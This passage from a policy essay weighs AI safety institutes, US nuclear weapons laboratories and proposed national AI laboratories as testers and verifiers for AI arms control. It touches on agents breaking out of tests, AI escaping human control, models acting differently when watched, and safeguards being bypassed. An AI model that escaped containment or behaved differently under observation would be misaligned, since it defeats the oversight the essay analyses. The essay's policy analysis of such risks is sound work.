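Burnham also offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and to companies that want independent evaluations. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, had already said in April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with. In May the institute and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings, AISI announced.

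Borrowed expertise could be very useful to a G20 country with no testers of its own, because its leaders could ask someone other than an American company or the American government what a new model can do. But Britain can easily share only its methods. Its access to unreleased models depends on the companies, and in September it depended on the White House too. A company that lets British officials examine a model has not agreed to let them pass the details to Brazil or Indonesia.

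### The network of institutes and its joint tests

The institutes already do some of this sharing through a network they formed in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

In the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts not in a text it had been given. In 2025 members tested two other models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. In a third exercise that year, they examined AI agents, looking at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

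The organisers were more interested in their methods than in ranking the models. Two teams can give a model the same questions and still get different scores, because they word the instructions differently, allow a different number of attempts or disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Translation is another source of error, as is the common practice of using a second AI model to grade the answers. In the exercise on languages, human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI grader. The parties to an agreement would have to settle all this in advance, along with the testing budget.

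American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988 when they agreed on how rock carries a shock wave before measuring each other's nuclear explosions. The AI exercises were much easier politically. The members are mostly allies, none was trying to catch another cheating, and the language tests used open-weight models. The exercises have shown that institutes can compare methods, but not that a suspicious government would accept another's result.

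By July 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That month its members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference and completed their first guide to best practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute presents the network's work as a way to build trust in AI and help people adopt it, as well as to understand how AI systems behave.

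The network's narrower purpose may suit arms control quite well, though dropping "safety" from its name might look like a retreat. Britain and the United States made similar changes to the names of their own institutes in 2025. Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous can still agree on how to measure what it does, and the American centre has remained a member under an administration that dislikes international rules. Nuclear seismologists were likewise most useful when they argued about seismic magnitudes and rock rather than the merits of a test ban.

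The network's membership is a bigger limitation for the Manchester Compact. Only eight of the G20's 21 members belong to the network in their own right, and China, India, Brazil and Russia are not among them.

### Who could be the Chinese counterpart

China has the strongest claim after the United States to a place in any serious agreement, because its companies build the best open models. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is a coalition of existing universities, think tanks and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a government agency with its own large testing staff.

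This makes it a convenient partner for talks but a doubtful one for verification. A partner in verification would need the expertise to test frontier models, the right to examine those of Chinese companies, and the trust of China's leaders. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the expertise. Unlike the British institute, it trains its own large models, and in 2025 it published tests of models' dangerous abilities. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the right to examine models. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though those assessments deal largely with forbidden content.

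China might find it easier than Britain to create a technical authority in one respect, because the state can already make companies submit their models. It would also need people who know what to look for. Foreign governments would then have to decide whether to believe its findings, and unlike the Americans in 1988, they might have no measurements of their own to compare them with.

The more promising channel for now is the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing opened in the autumn of 2026. The British institute could offer to help, but China would probably see it as an American ally that needs American companies' cooperation to do its job.

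A modest joint test would need little permission. American and Chinese teams could download the same open model, agree on a set of cyber tasks and a computing budget, run the tests separately and compare results. They would find out whether they can agree on what a model can do, though they would learn nothing about each other's secret models. The teams would also get to know each other, and Hecker and Mikhailov both came to value that kind of contact more than the measurements in 1988.

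### Reactions to the British plan

Analysts at Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank in London, have supported a larger British role while doubting that Britain can achieve much alone. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against the loss of control of AI, but that it needs support from the United States and China. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was more hopeful about other countries. It found that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate on AI, and urged Britain to help them.

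The two positions are compatible if middle powers agree on methods first and bring in the United States and China later. They could develop shared tests, train inspectors and decide what evidence they want from companies. But on their own, countries that do not build frontier models can limit them only by agreeing not to buy them. Few governments would want to give up the best models for long while their competitors kept using them.

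tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, suggests a more practical contribution. He wants Britain to lead in building technology that checks whether parties to an AI agreement are keeping it, with the institute first joining existing projects and later starting its own. He runs a company that works on verification and openly admits to promoting his own business. The proposal is still sensible, because verification equipment could be useful whatever the agreement turned out to say, and Britain would not need early access to American models to build it. The United States did something similar with Project Vela, which it began while the test ban talks were still going on.

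The most pessimistic view came in March, before Burnham's announcement. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. They recommended preparing for such a crisis.

Burnham has treated a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, as a warning of this kind. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But an attack on a British ministry is not a crisis for the United States or China, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July did not lead to an international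 agreement either. If a worse incident does, governments will have to write rules quickly and will probably use whatever standards the institutes have ready.

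## What the weapons laboratories themselves do with AI

The United States might not need a new institution to advise it on limiting AI, because its nuclear weapons laboratories already work on the technology. Livermore alone has nearly 10,000 staff, far more than the US centre for testing AI. The laboratories also have secure computers, staff with security clearances and directors whom senators are used to questioning. Some bills in Congress would have their parent department, the Department of Energy, test frontier models. So far, though, the laboratories have mainly been customers of AI companies.

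### Company models on classified computers

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, Microsoft would take part, and researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had since moved to a classified network and was running the newer o3 by late August. According to ExecutiveGov, its uses include research on safeguards against biological threats and on how plutonium ages, which is important because the United States keeps old warheads without testing them.

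Livermore also uses Anthropic's Claude, which it extended to its whole staff in July 2025 for work that included research on nuclear deterrence, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

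CSIS reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build scientific AI models with industry. In November 2025 Trump launched a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission, to speed up research with AI. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts its size at $5 billion and reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 of its projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

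Companies also take part in the secret work. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, opened a cloud computing service with Amazon Web Services for secret weapons data. NNSA (2026) said the service will house the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission.

The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is 500 times what Congress allocated to the US centre for 2026. But these projects use AI to study other things. A physicist who asks a model for help every day will learn where it gets physics wrong, but will learn much less about how its maker trained it or whether it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

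Running a company's model on a government computer gives testers a great advantage. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), from a lawsuit over whether Anthropic was a security risk, notes that the company undisputedly has no backdoor into its models once they are in a national security system. Anthropic therefore presumably can't watch what testers ask or switch the model off during a test. A laboratory could also study an installed model for months, whereas the UK institute had only a few days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

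But a contract to use a model may not allow laboratory staff to retrain it or examine its internal workings. The model may also be old by the time they get it. About seven months passed between the Venado agreement and the announcement that o3 was running, and a delay that long is far too long for testing models before release.

### Testing models for dangerous knowledge

NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge of nuclear weapons in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing o1's reasoning ability.

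Companies need this help most with nuclear weapons because the 1946 secrecy law can cover even designs by people with no access to secrets. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976 and whose work the government classified. A company that asked its model to design a bomb from public information might create a classified document, and it would probably have no employees who could tell whether the design would work.

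The laboratories have less of a monopoly on expertise in chemical and biological weapons than in nuclear weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used virology tasks developed with private organisations, including SecureBio and Deloitte, and Anthropic's own panel of experts. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. A trusted government body could help settle such disagreements, but it would not have to be a nuclear weapons laboratory.

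### A filter for nuclear questions

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories on a filter to tell dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent about a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude. They then listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories.

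NNSA could not reveal its secrets to Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the filter on invented questions. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from NNSA's examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the filter, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

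The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were dangerous, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of 80. In ordinary use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small error rate could mean that most alarms are false.

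False alarms did appear when Anthropic began running the filter on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the filter flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers. This was a fair test in that they did not know the filter was running, but their prompts were deliberately suspicious, and someone really trying to build a bomb would probably be more careful.

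Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the filter security theatre. She argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* that the filter is moot if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training. Phillips's bomb design is a partial answer, since he had not seen any secrets either. But Khlaaf's objection is hard to settle in public because NNSA tested Claude in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the model knew anything worth blocking.

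The weapons laboratories and their parent agency, NNSA, were well qualified to identify dangerous questions. Their knowledge also helped in the joint nuclear tests of 1988, but the two governments could see those results for themselves. With the filter, NNSA could check the labels on invented prompts but had to rely on Anthropic's account of how well it worked on real ones. An agreement that required companies to block nuclear questions would also need someone to check the real traffic. Knowledge of warheads would help very little with a limit on how capable a model may be in general.

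Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose AI-Nuclear Workstream aims to develop a common understanding of nuclear risks and how to test for them. Other companies can choose to adopt a similar filter.

### The government's break with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company had refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Claude was then available across Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

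It is not publicly clear whether NNSA kept testing Claude. If it stopped, the government could no longer assess the model's nuclear knowledge, while the public could still ask Claude questions. A similar problem arose in June, when parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Trump had just chosen the agency to classify frontier models.

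A federal judge paused the ban in March (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). In the later summary judgment order, the court found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its one remaining objection specific to the company was a lack of "trust", partly because of how Anthropic had talked to the press. Even so, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

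Objections from foreign governments are less of a threat to a US weapons laboratory than to the UK institute, but the US president can cut the laboratory off from an AI company he dislikes. A president would not have barred Los Alamos from examining a warhead because he was angry with its builders.

### How three Los Alamos authors see the job

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, November 2025) argues that America's existing defence plans cannot by themselves keep the country safe from threats that AI makes possible. Two of the three researchers work at Los Alamos and the third is a guest scientist there. The laboratory's National Security AI Office helped fund the paper, but that does not make it official policy.

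Generous and colleagues start with how long weapons stay in service. The navy expects to use its next missile submarines until late this century, so planners have to guess what science will make possible over several decades. AI makes those guesses much less reliable. In the main competition for predicting protein structures, for example, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. They calculate that, at that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved.

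They also expect AI to make weapons research much cheaper. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might spend a year and over $1 million to find one promising idea for breaking a code. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods for a few hundred dollars. The comparison favors AI, since a thousand machine-made attempts might not include a single promising one. But when answers are easy to check, an attacker can try an enormous number of methods and needs only one to work.

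Their main proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing centre where large numbers of AI agents would look for new threats and defences. It would also evaluate how adversaries might use AI, ideally in the short period after a powerful model is created and before it spreads. They admit that the laboratories do not yet work on the necessary scale and have little ability to use the most powerful models for many defence purposes. They therefore want closer partnerships with AI companies.

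They do this research themselves because, they argue, "Without trying ourselves it is not possible to know" what an enemy's AI might discover. This is close to the laboratories' old argument for nuclear testing, and it may well be right. But an agreement banning AI research on new weapons would take away the method they rely on to give warning. A rival would also find it hard to tell research meant to anticipate an attack from research meant to prepare one. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a wide variety of new weapons in case AI defeats the present ones, but acknowledge that this could start "a destabilizing arms race".

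They credit arms control with helping to make the nuclear age safer, and they recommend exploring treaties on military AI and rules about attacking another country's AI infrastructure. They also worry about AI escaping human control, because threats of retaliation might not deter it. They want an isolated computer for studying such systems, and teams ready to respond if one escapes. But the agreements they discuss cover how armies use AI or attack one another's AI, and would not limit how capable a model anyone may build.

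### The laboratories as AI testers

The weapons laboratories have lasting support and standing with politicians, both of which the AI institutes badly need. Laboratory staff can spend whole careers there under long contracts, and presidents and senators already listen to the laboratories' directors. The laboratories could also run tests too secret for the UK institute to share with most other countries.

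But the laboratories, like the institutes, have no first-hand experience of training frontier models and no guaranteed right to examine the newest ones. CSIS notes that private firms drove the development of frontier AI, while the Defense Department had largely led on earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. Giving the job to Los Alamos would therefore put better-funded and more influential people in much the same position as the institutes' testers. They might be more likely to succeed in demanding access, since a company would find it harder to ignore a laboratory that senators trust.

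The weapons laboratories may be better suited to building verification equipment than to testing models. They have been building such equipment since the 1960s, and checking what happens inside a data centre might have more in common with that work than with testing a chatbot.

Keeping valuable AI models close to nuclear research is also risky. CSIS warns that spies who only wanted to steal a company's AI could appear to be probing nuclear systems, and the United States might respond much more forcefully than it would to ordinary industrial espionage.

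The laboratories' own use of AI gives them a stake that the institutes do not have. A cap on frontier models could deny them better tools for nuclear deterrence research. If a president asked the directors whether the country could accept a cap, they might object for both good and selfish reasons, as their predecessors did in 1978, and senators would listen. Exempting the laboratories' classified computers would be the obvious way to win the directors over, but China would find those computers the hardest to inspect, so Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that Washington was using them to evade the agreement.

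## Proposals for a national AI laboratory

The weapons laboratories, like the AI institutes, lack experience of training frontier models and a guaranteed right to examine them. Several proposals made since 2023 are meant to fill these gaps, ranging from a small research centre run by a contractor to a government project that would train models more powerful than any company's. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone can judge this technology well without building it.

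### The gap in scale

Los Alamos had at least 7,000 staff in 1999. The UK institute had about 200 in June 2026, and the US centre probably had no more than 65 in July. Los Alamos was therefore at least 35 times as large as the UK institute and probably over 100 times as large as the US centre.

The funding gap is wider. In 2025 the US budget for nuclear weapons research, testing and engineering was $3.28 billion, about 40 times the UK institute's yearly budget and over 200 times the US centre's 2026 funding.

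AI companies spend heavily on computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, at no more than $200 million. If the true cost was close to that, one training run cost 13 times the US centre's 2026 funding and more than twice the UK institute's yearly budget. OpenAI has also promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory £100 million in credits, one and a half times that budget.

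Testing a model costs much less than training one, so most of the proposals would close only a small part of this gap.

| Design | Legal form | Cost | Staff | Computing | Access to company models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department | Tens of millions of dollars a year, or about $130 million for the full version | Dozens, or about 700 | Millions of dollars a year | Voluntary |
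| CAISI+ | Enlarged US centre, inside the Commerce Department | $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff | 128–512 specialised chips under very high security | Voluntary at first |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department programme | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Compulsory |
| Existing FFRDCs | Contractors to the Defence Department | No new budget proposed | Already employed | Existing secure facilities | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
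| State-led project | Joint venture between government and companies | Several billion dollars | Not specified | Government data centres | Compulsory for the riskiest work |

### Two plans for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the same legal form as the weapons laboratories, run by a university or non-profit contractor. The main reason is hiring. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A contractor could pay more than the civil service and offer the freedom to publish.

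The figures for the full version come from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center at Carnegie Mellon University with roughly 700 staff. They are probably too low for an AI laboratory. A budget of $130 million is about $186,000 a person, which would have to cover computing and offices as well as pay. A laboratory that recruited experienced people from frontier companies would have to be smaller or more expensive.

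The proposed laboratory's mission is a bigger problem for arms control. The laboratory would evaluate models, but it would also help the Commerce Department promote American AI exports and support its trade negotiators. The US centre already has conflicting duties of this kind, and a contractor's independence would not remove them.

A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, instead proposes enlarging the US centre into CAISI+. Its running costs would be close to what Britain already spends, at about four to ten times the centre's 2026 funding. The hiring plans might conflict with the House bill to put the centre into law, which limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can recruit. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it because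 nobody yet knew the right number.

CAISI+ would have the access to leaders that the centre lacks. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior officials. But the director would have to decide when to issue a warning, whereas the weapons laboratories' directors answer the same question every year. The nearest equivalent in the CAISI+ plan is an annual report to Congress on the organisation's risk assessments and performance.

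The main difficulty with computing is security. The plan would need only 128 to 512 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Colossus data centre has 200,000, so even a 512-GPU cluster would be about one thirtieth the size of Meta's and one four-hundredth the size of xAI's. But some tests require a copy of a model's weights, and an institute that held the weights of several companies' best models would be an attractive target for spies.

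The plan therefore calls for a building disconnected from outside networks and protected at Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached even level 3. If the government could not build such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights.

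In the meantime, the centre could borrow classified computers from the Energy Department. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the plan, also recommends exempting sensitive commercial information from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption would make companies more willing to share information, but would make it harder for outsiders to check the centre's work.

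Neither plan would give testers a legal right to examine a company's model. The CAISI+ plan would only have the White House study whether the government needs that right.

### Compulsory access

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. On request, they would have to hand over their code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

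No AI institute has access on these terms. But the bill requires companies to take part in the tests without requiring their models to pass. The department would send the company a report on the risks, but the bill does not let the energy secretary block a release because of bad results. The ban also applies only to models that leave the company's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally, which is a serious gap if the danger is AI doing AI research.

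The computing threshold may also become outdated as training methods improve. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

The bill does not specify a budget or staff size, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also does not mention the weapons laboratories, though the secretary could presumably use their staff and secure computers.

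On 19 November 2026 three members of the House published an outline of a newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release. The US centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight.

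This proposal comes closer to an arms control measure than anything in the Manchester Compact. The evaluators would see a model while its makers were still working on it. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Two rival bills, from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Lori Trahan, would leave the testing to independent organisations. All three proposals would give the government power to block dangerous models.

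### Existing research centres as assessors

The quickest option is to use organisations that already exist. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the secret cyber threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director also helps set the standard, so nobody else with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

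As a remedy, it proposes that the Defence Department appoint existing FFRDCs as outside assessors. Candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have staff with security clearances and secure facilities, and already work with the agencies carrying out the order. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

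This would give the NSA something like the review that Livermore gives Los Alamos. But it would take time, and the order allows no more than 30 days to examine a model. The assessors would also depend on companies volunteering, and on the Defence Department, which pays them and wants to use AI. They would therefore have some stake in any dispute over a limit on military AI.

### A government project to build frontier models

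The most ambitious proposal is for the state to build frontier models itself. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted the US government to bring the leading AI companies into a joint project, overseen by the Energy Department or another civilian agency. Companies could continue low-risk work as before. For medium-risk work, such as training models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would disclose their plans and accept audits. They could do the riskiest training only in secure, government-owned data centres.

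The project would also build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies. The foundation considered this the only way to learn what such models can do years before companies build them. If the results were frightening, the government would have evidence for stopping.

In 2023, several billion dollars would have paid for at least 15 training runs as expensive as GPT-4's, but the same sum would buy a much smaller lead now. In 2024, Belfield expected a single frontier training run to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later. To stay years ahead of the market, a government would have to outspend companies whose own spending was rising at that rate.

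Congress has considered programmes on this scale. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* describes a 2024 bill, since lapsed, that would have spent $2.4 billion a year for five years on developing AI for science and national security, along with some risk evaluation. That is at least 15 times the yearly cost of CAISI+.

Belfield proposed sharing the work among the United States, its allies and companies. He thought this would be more legitimate than a project run by one country or one company, and it might reassure allies, but China would still be outside it. The foundation's comparison to the Manhattan Project is unhelpful here, since the Soviet Union hurried to copy the weapon that project built.

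*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government-run project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. The proposals include a board of technical experts with legal power to forbid new training runs, a team that would assess risks separately from the people managing those risks, and rules for emergency pauses. Another unit would develop ways to verify international limits on AI. The project would therefore take part in an arms race while preparing for ways to end one, as the weapons laboratories did when they built both bombs and satellites to detect nuclear tests.

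She also notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president force companies to take part, but that this is contested, particularly without support from Congress. Some people would also oppose a national laboratory on principle. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that calls for the government to manage or own powerful technology have accompanied every major technological revolution. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but the United States kept nuclear weapons in state hands, and few people regret it.

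### The encryption flaws of December 2026

Both sides of the argument over building a national AI laboratory can find some recent evidence in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government adopted to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they are not publishing their methods.

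The government made the first announcement, on 2 December. According to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, however, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, although a flaw can be serious without being easy to exploit right away. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

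The NSA has employed expert cryptographers for decades, yet it heard about these flaws from two companies, and British officials heard about them from Washington. This seems to support the view that a body which does not build frontier models will always learn second-hand.

But the researchers found the weaknesses by testing the models, and government cryptographers might have found them too with the same models, computing and time. The companies' advantage was early access, which they had because they built the models. A government could get early access by law or by placing evaluators inside the companies.

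The confirmation instead supports the view that checking is easier than building. Someone who knows how an attack works can follow the mathematics or try the attack, which is usually much easier than discovering it. Checking takes skill in cryptography but does not obviously require experience training AI models.

Few judgements about AI are this easy to check. A successful attack proves that a model can find attacks, but no comparable evidence would prove that a model cannot find them, or that it will follow its developers' instructions when there is no sign that it is being monitored.

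The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She may be right, and weapons designers used to say much the same about nuclear tests. To judge the argument, a government would have to know how hard the discoveries were to make: how capable a model, how much computing and how much human help they required. The companies have withheld most of this information from the public. If they have told the government, officials must still rely on the companies' account unless somebody repeats the work.

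### What a tester can establish

Much of the dispute depends on how much access a tester has.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | That the model can do a task despite its safeguards | What it could do without them |
| Safeguards off, reasoning visible | What a thief or a skilled attacker could get from the model | Whether a failure means inability or a poor prompt |
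| Permission to retrain | Whether some extra training brings out a hidden ability | Whether more or better training would |
| Weights on the tester's own computers | How the model works inside, and how it does on secret tests | How the company made it |
| Training records | How much computing and what data went into the model | Whether the records are complete |
| Presence in the company and its data centres | Whether the company is training something it has not declared | What happens at sites nobody has declared |

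Verifying a limit on what models may do would mainly require access to the models. Verifying a cap on training would require access to the records and the data centres, because even a tester with the weights could not easily work out how much computing produced them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers everything up to and including the training records, so it would be much more useful for verifying a cap than either plan for the Commerce Department. It does not provide for inspections, but it would require the energy secretary to draw up proposals for monitoring the use of AI hardware.

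Belfield describes a way to monitor data centres without reading a company's secrets. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. American and Soviet scientists reached a similar compromise in 1988 with their cables. The method only works for chips the auditor knows about.

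### Can a judge do without building?

Testing a model only after it is finished may be too late. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model could become dangerous during training, or while only its developers are using it, and that the people working on it would be the first to know. The US government's response to Fable 5 in June 2026 also suggests that officials knew too little. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the government "was apparently caught by surprise" and had to scramble for a response.

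Developers have no great advantage over outsiders in finding flaws in their own models, and they have less reason to look for embarrassing ones. Researchers at Amazon found the way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the UK institute has found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed in their own models. Developers are also sometimes surprised by new abilities in the models they build.

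Experience building AI models matters more for predicting what a limit would stop. If governments capped the computing that companies may use for training, somebody would have to estimate how much progress would continue through better methods. Companies keep their best methods secret, so an institute that has never trained a large model would have to rely on published research and on information from companies that would probably oppose the cap.

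The proposed National AI Laboratory might train smaller models from scratch, which would give its staff some of this experience for much less money. They would still have to guess whether a method that works on a small model works on a large one. Hiring people from frontier companies would help until their knowledge went out of date. Evaluators stationed inside the companies could keep their knowledge current, and this seems a better use of money than spending billions to repeat the companies' work.

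Checking a model takes less computing power than building one, but it is doubtful that it takes less scientific work. The CAISI+ estimate of a few hundred GPUs depends on testers knowing which tests to run. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* similarly argues that testers can learn a great deal about a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

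The article concludes that the government should license private testers instead of just funding the US centre. Private testers might attract investment that a government agency cannot. But gaps in the science are a reason to fund research wherever good researchers are willing to do it, and the proposed National AI Laboratory would largely be for that. Private testers would also need paying customers, most of whom would likely be companies that build AI models.

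An evaluator with no product of its own has a great advantage because it loses nothing by reporting bad news about a model. A state-led project would have models, staff and data centres to defend. Its leaders could come to need further training runs, much as the weapons laboratories needed further tests, and an agreement to stop would put their work at risk. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this danger by proposing a powerful board and a separate risk team. A government that built its own models would therefore still need such an evaluator.

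### Which conditions each design would meet

The state-led project is the only design that would give the government first-hand knowledge of building frontier models. A project costing billions would also have the attention of presidents and senators. But its size would make it a tempting target for budget cuts, and few foreign governments would believe it if it said the United States could safely stop.

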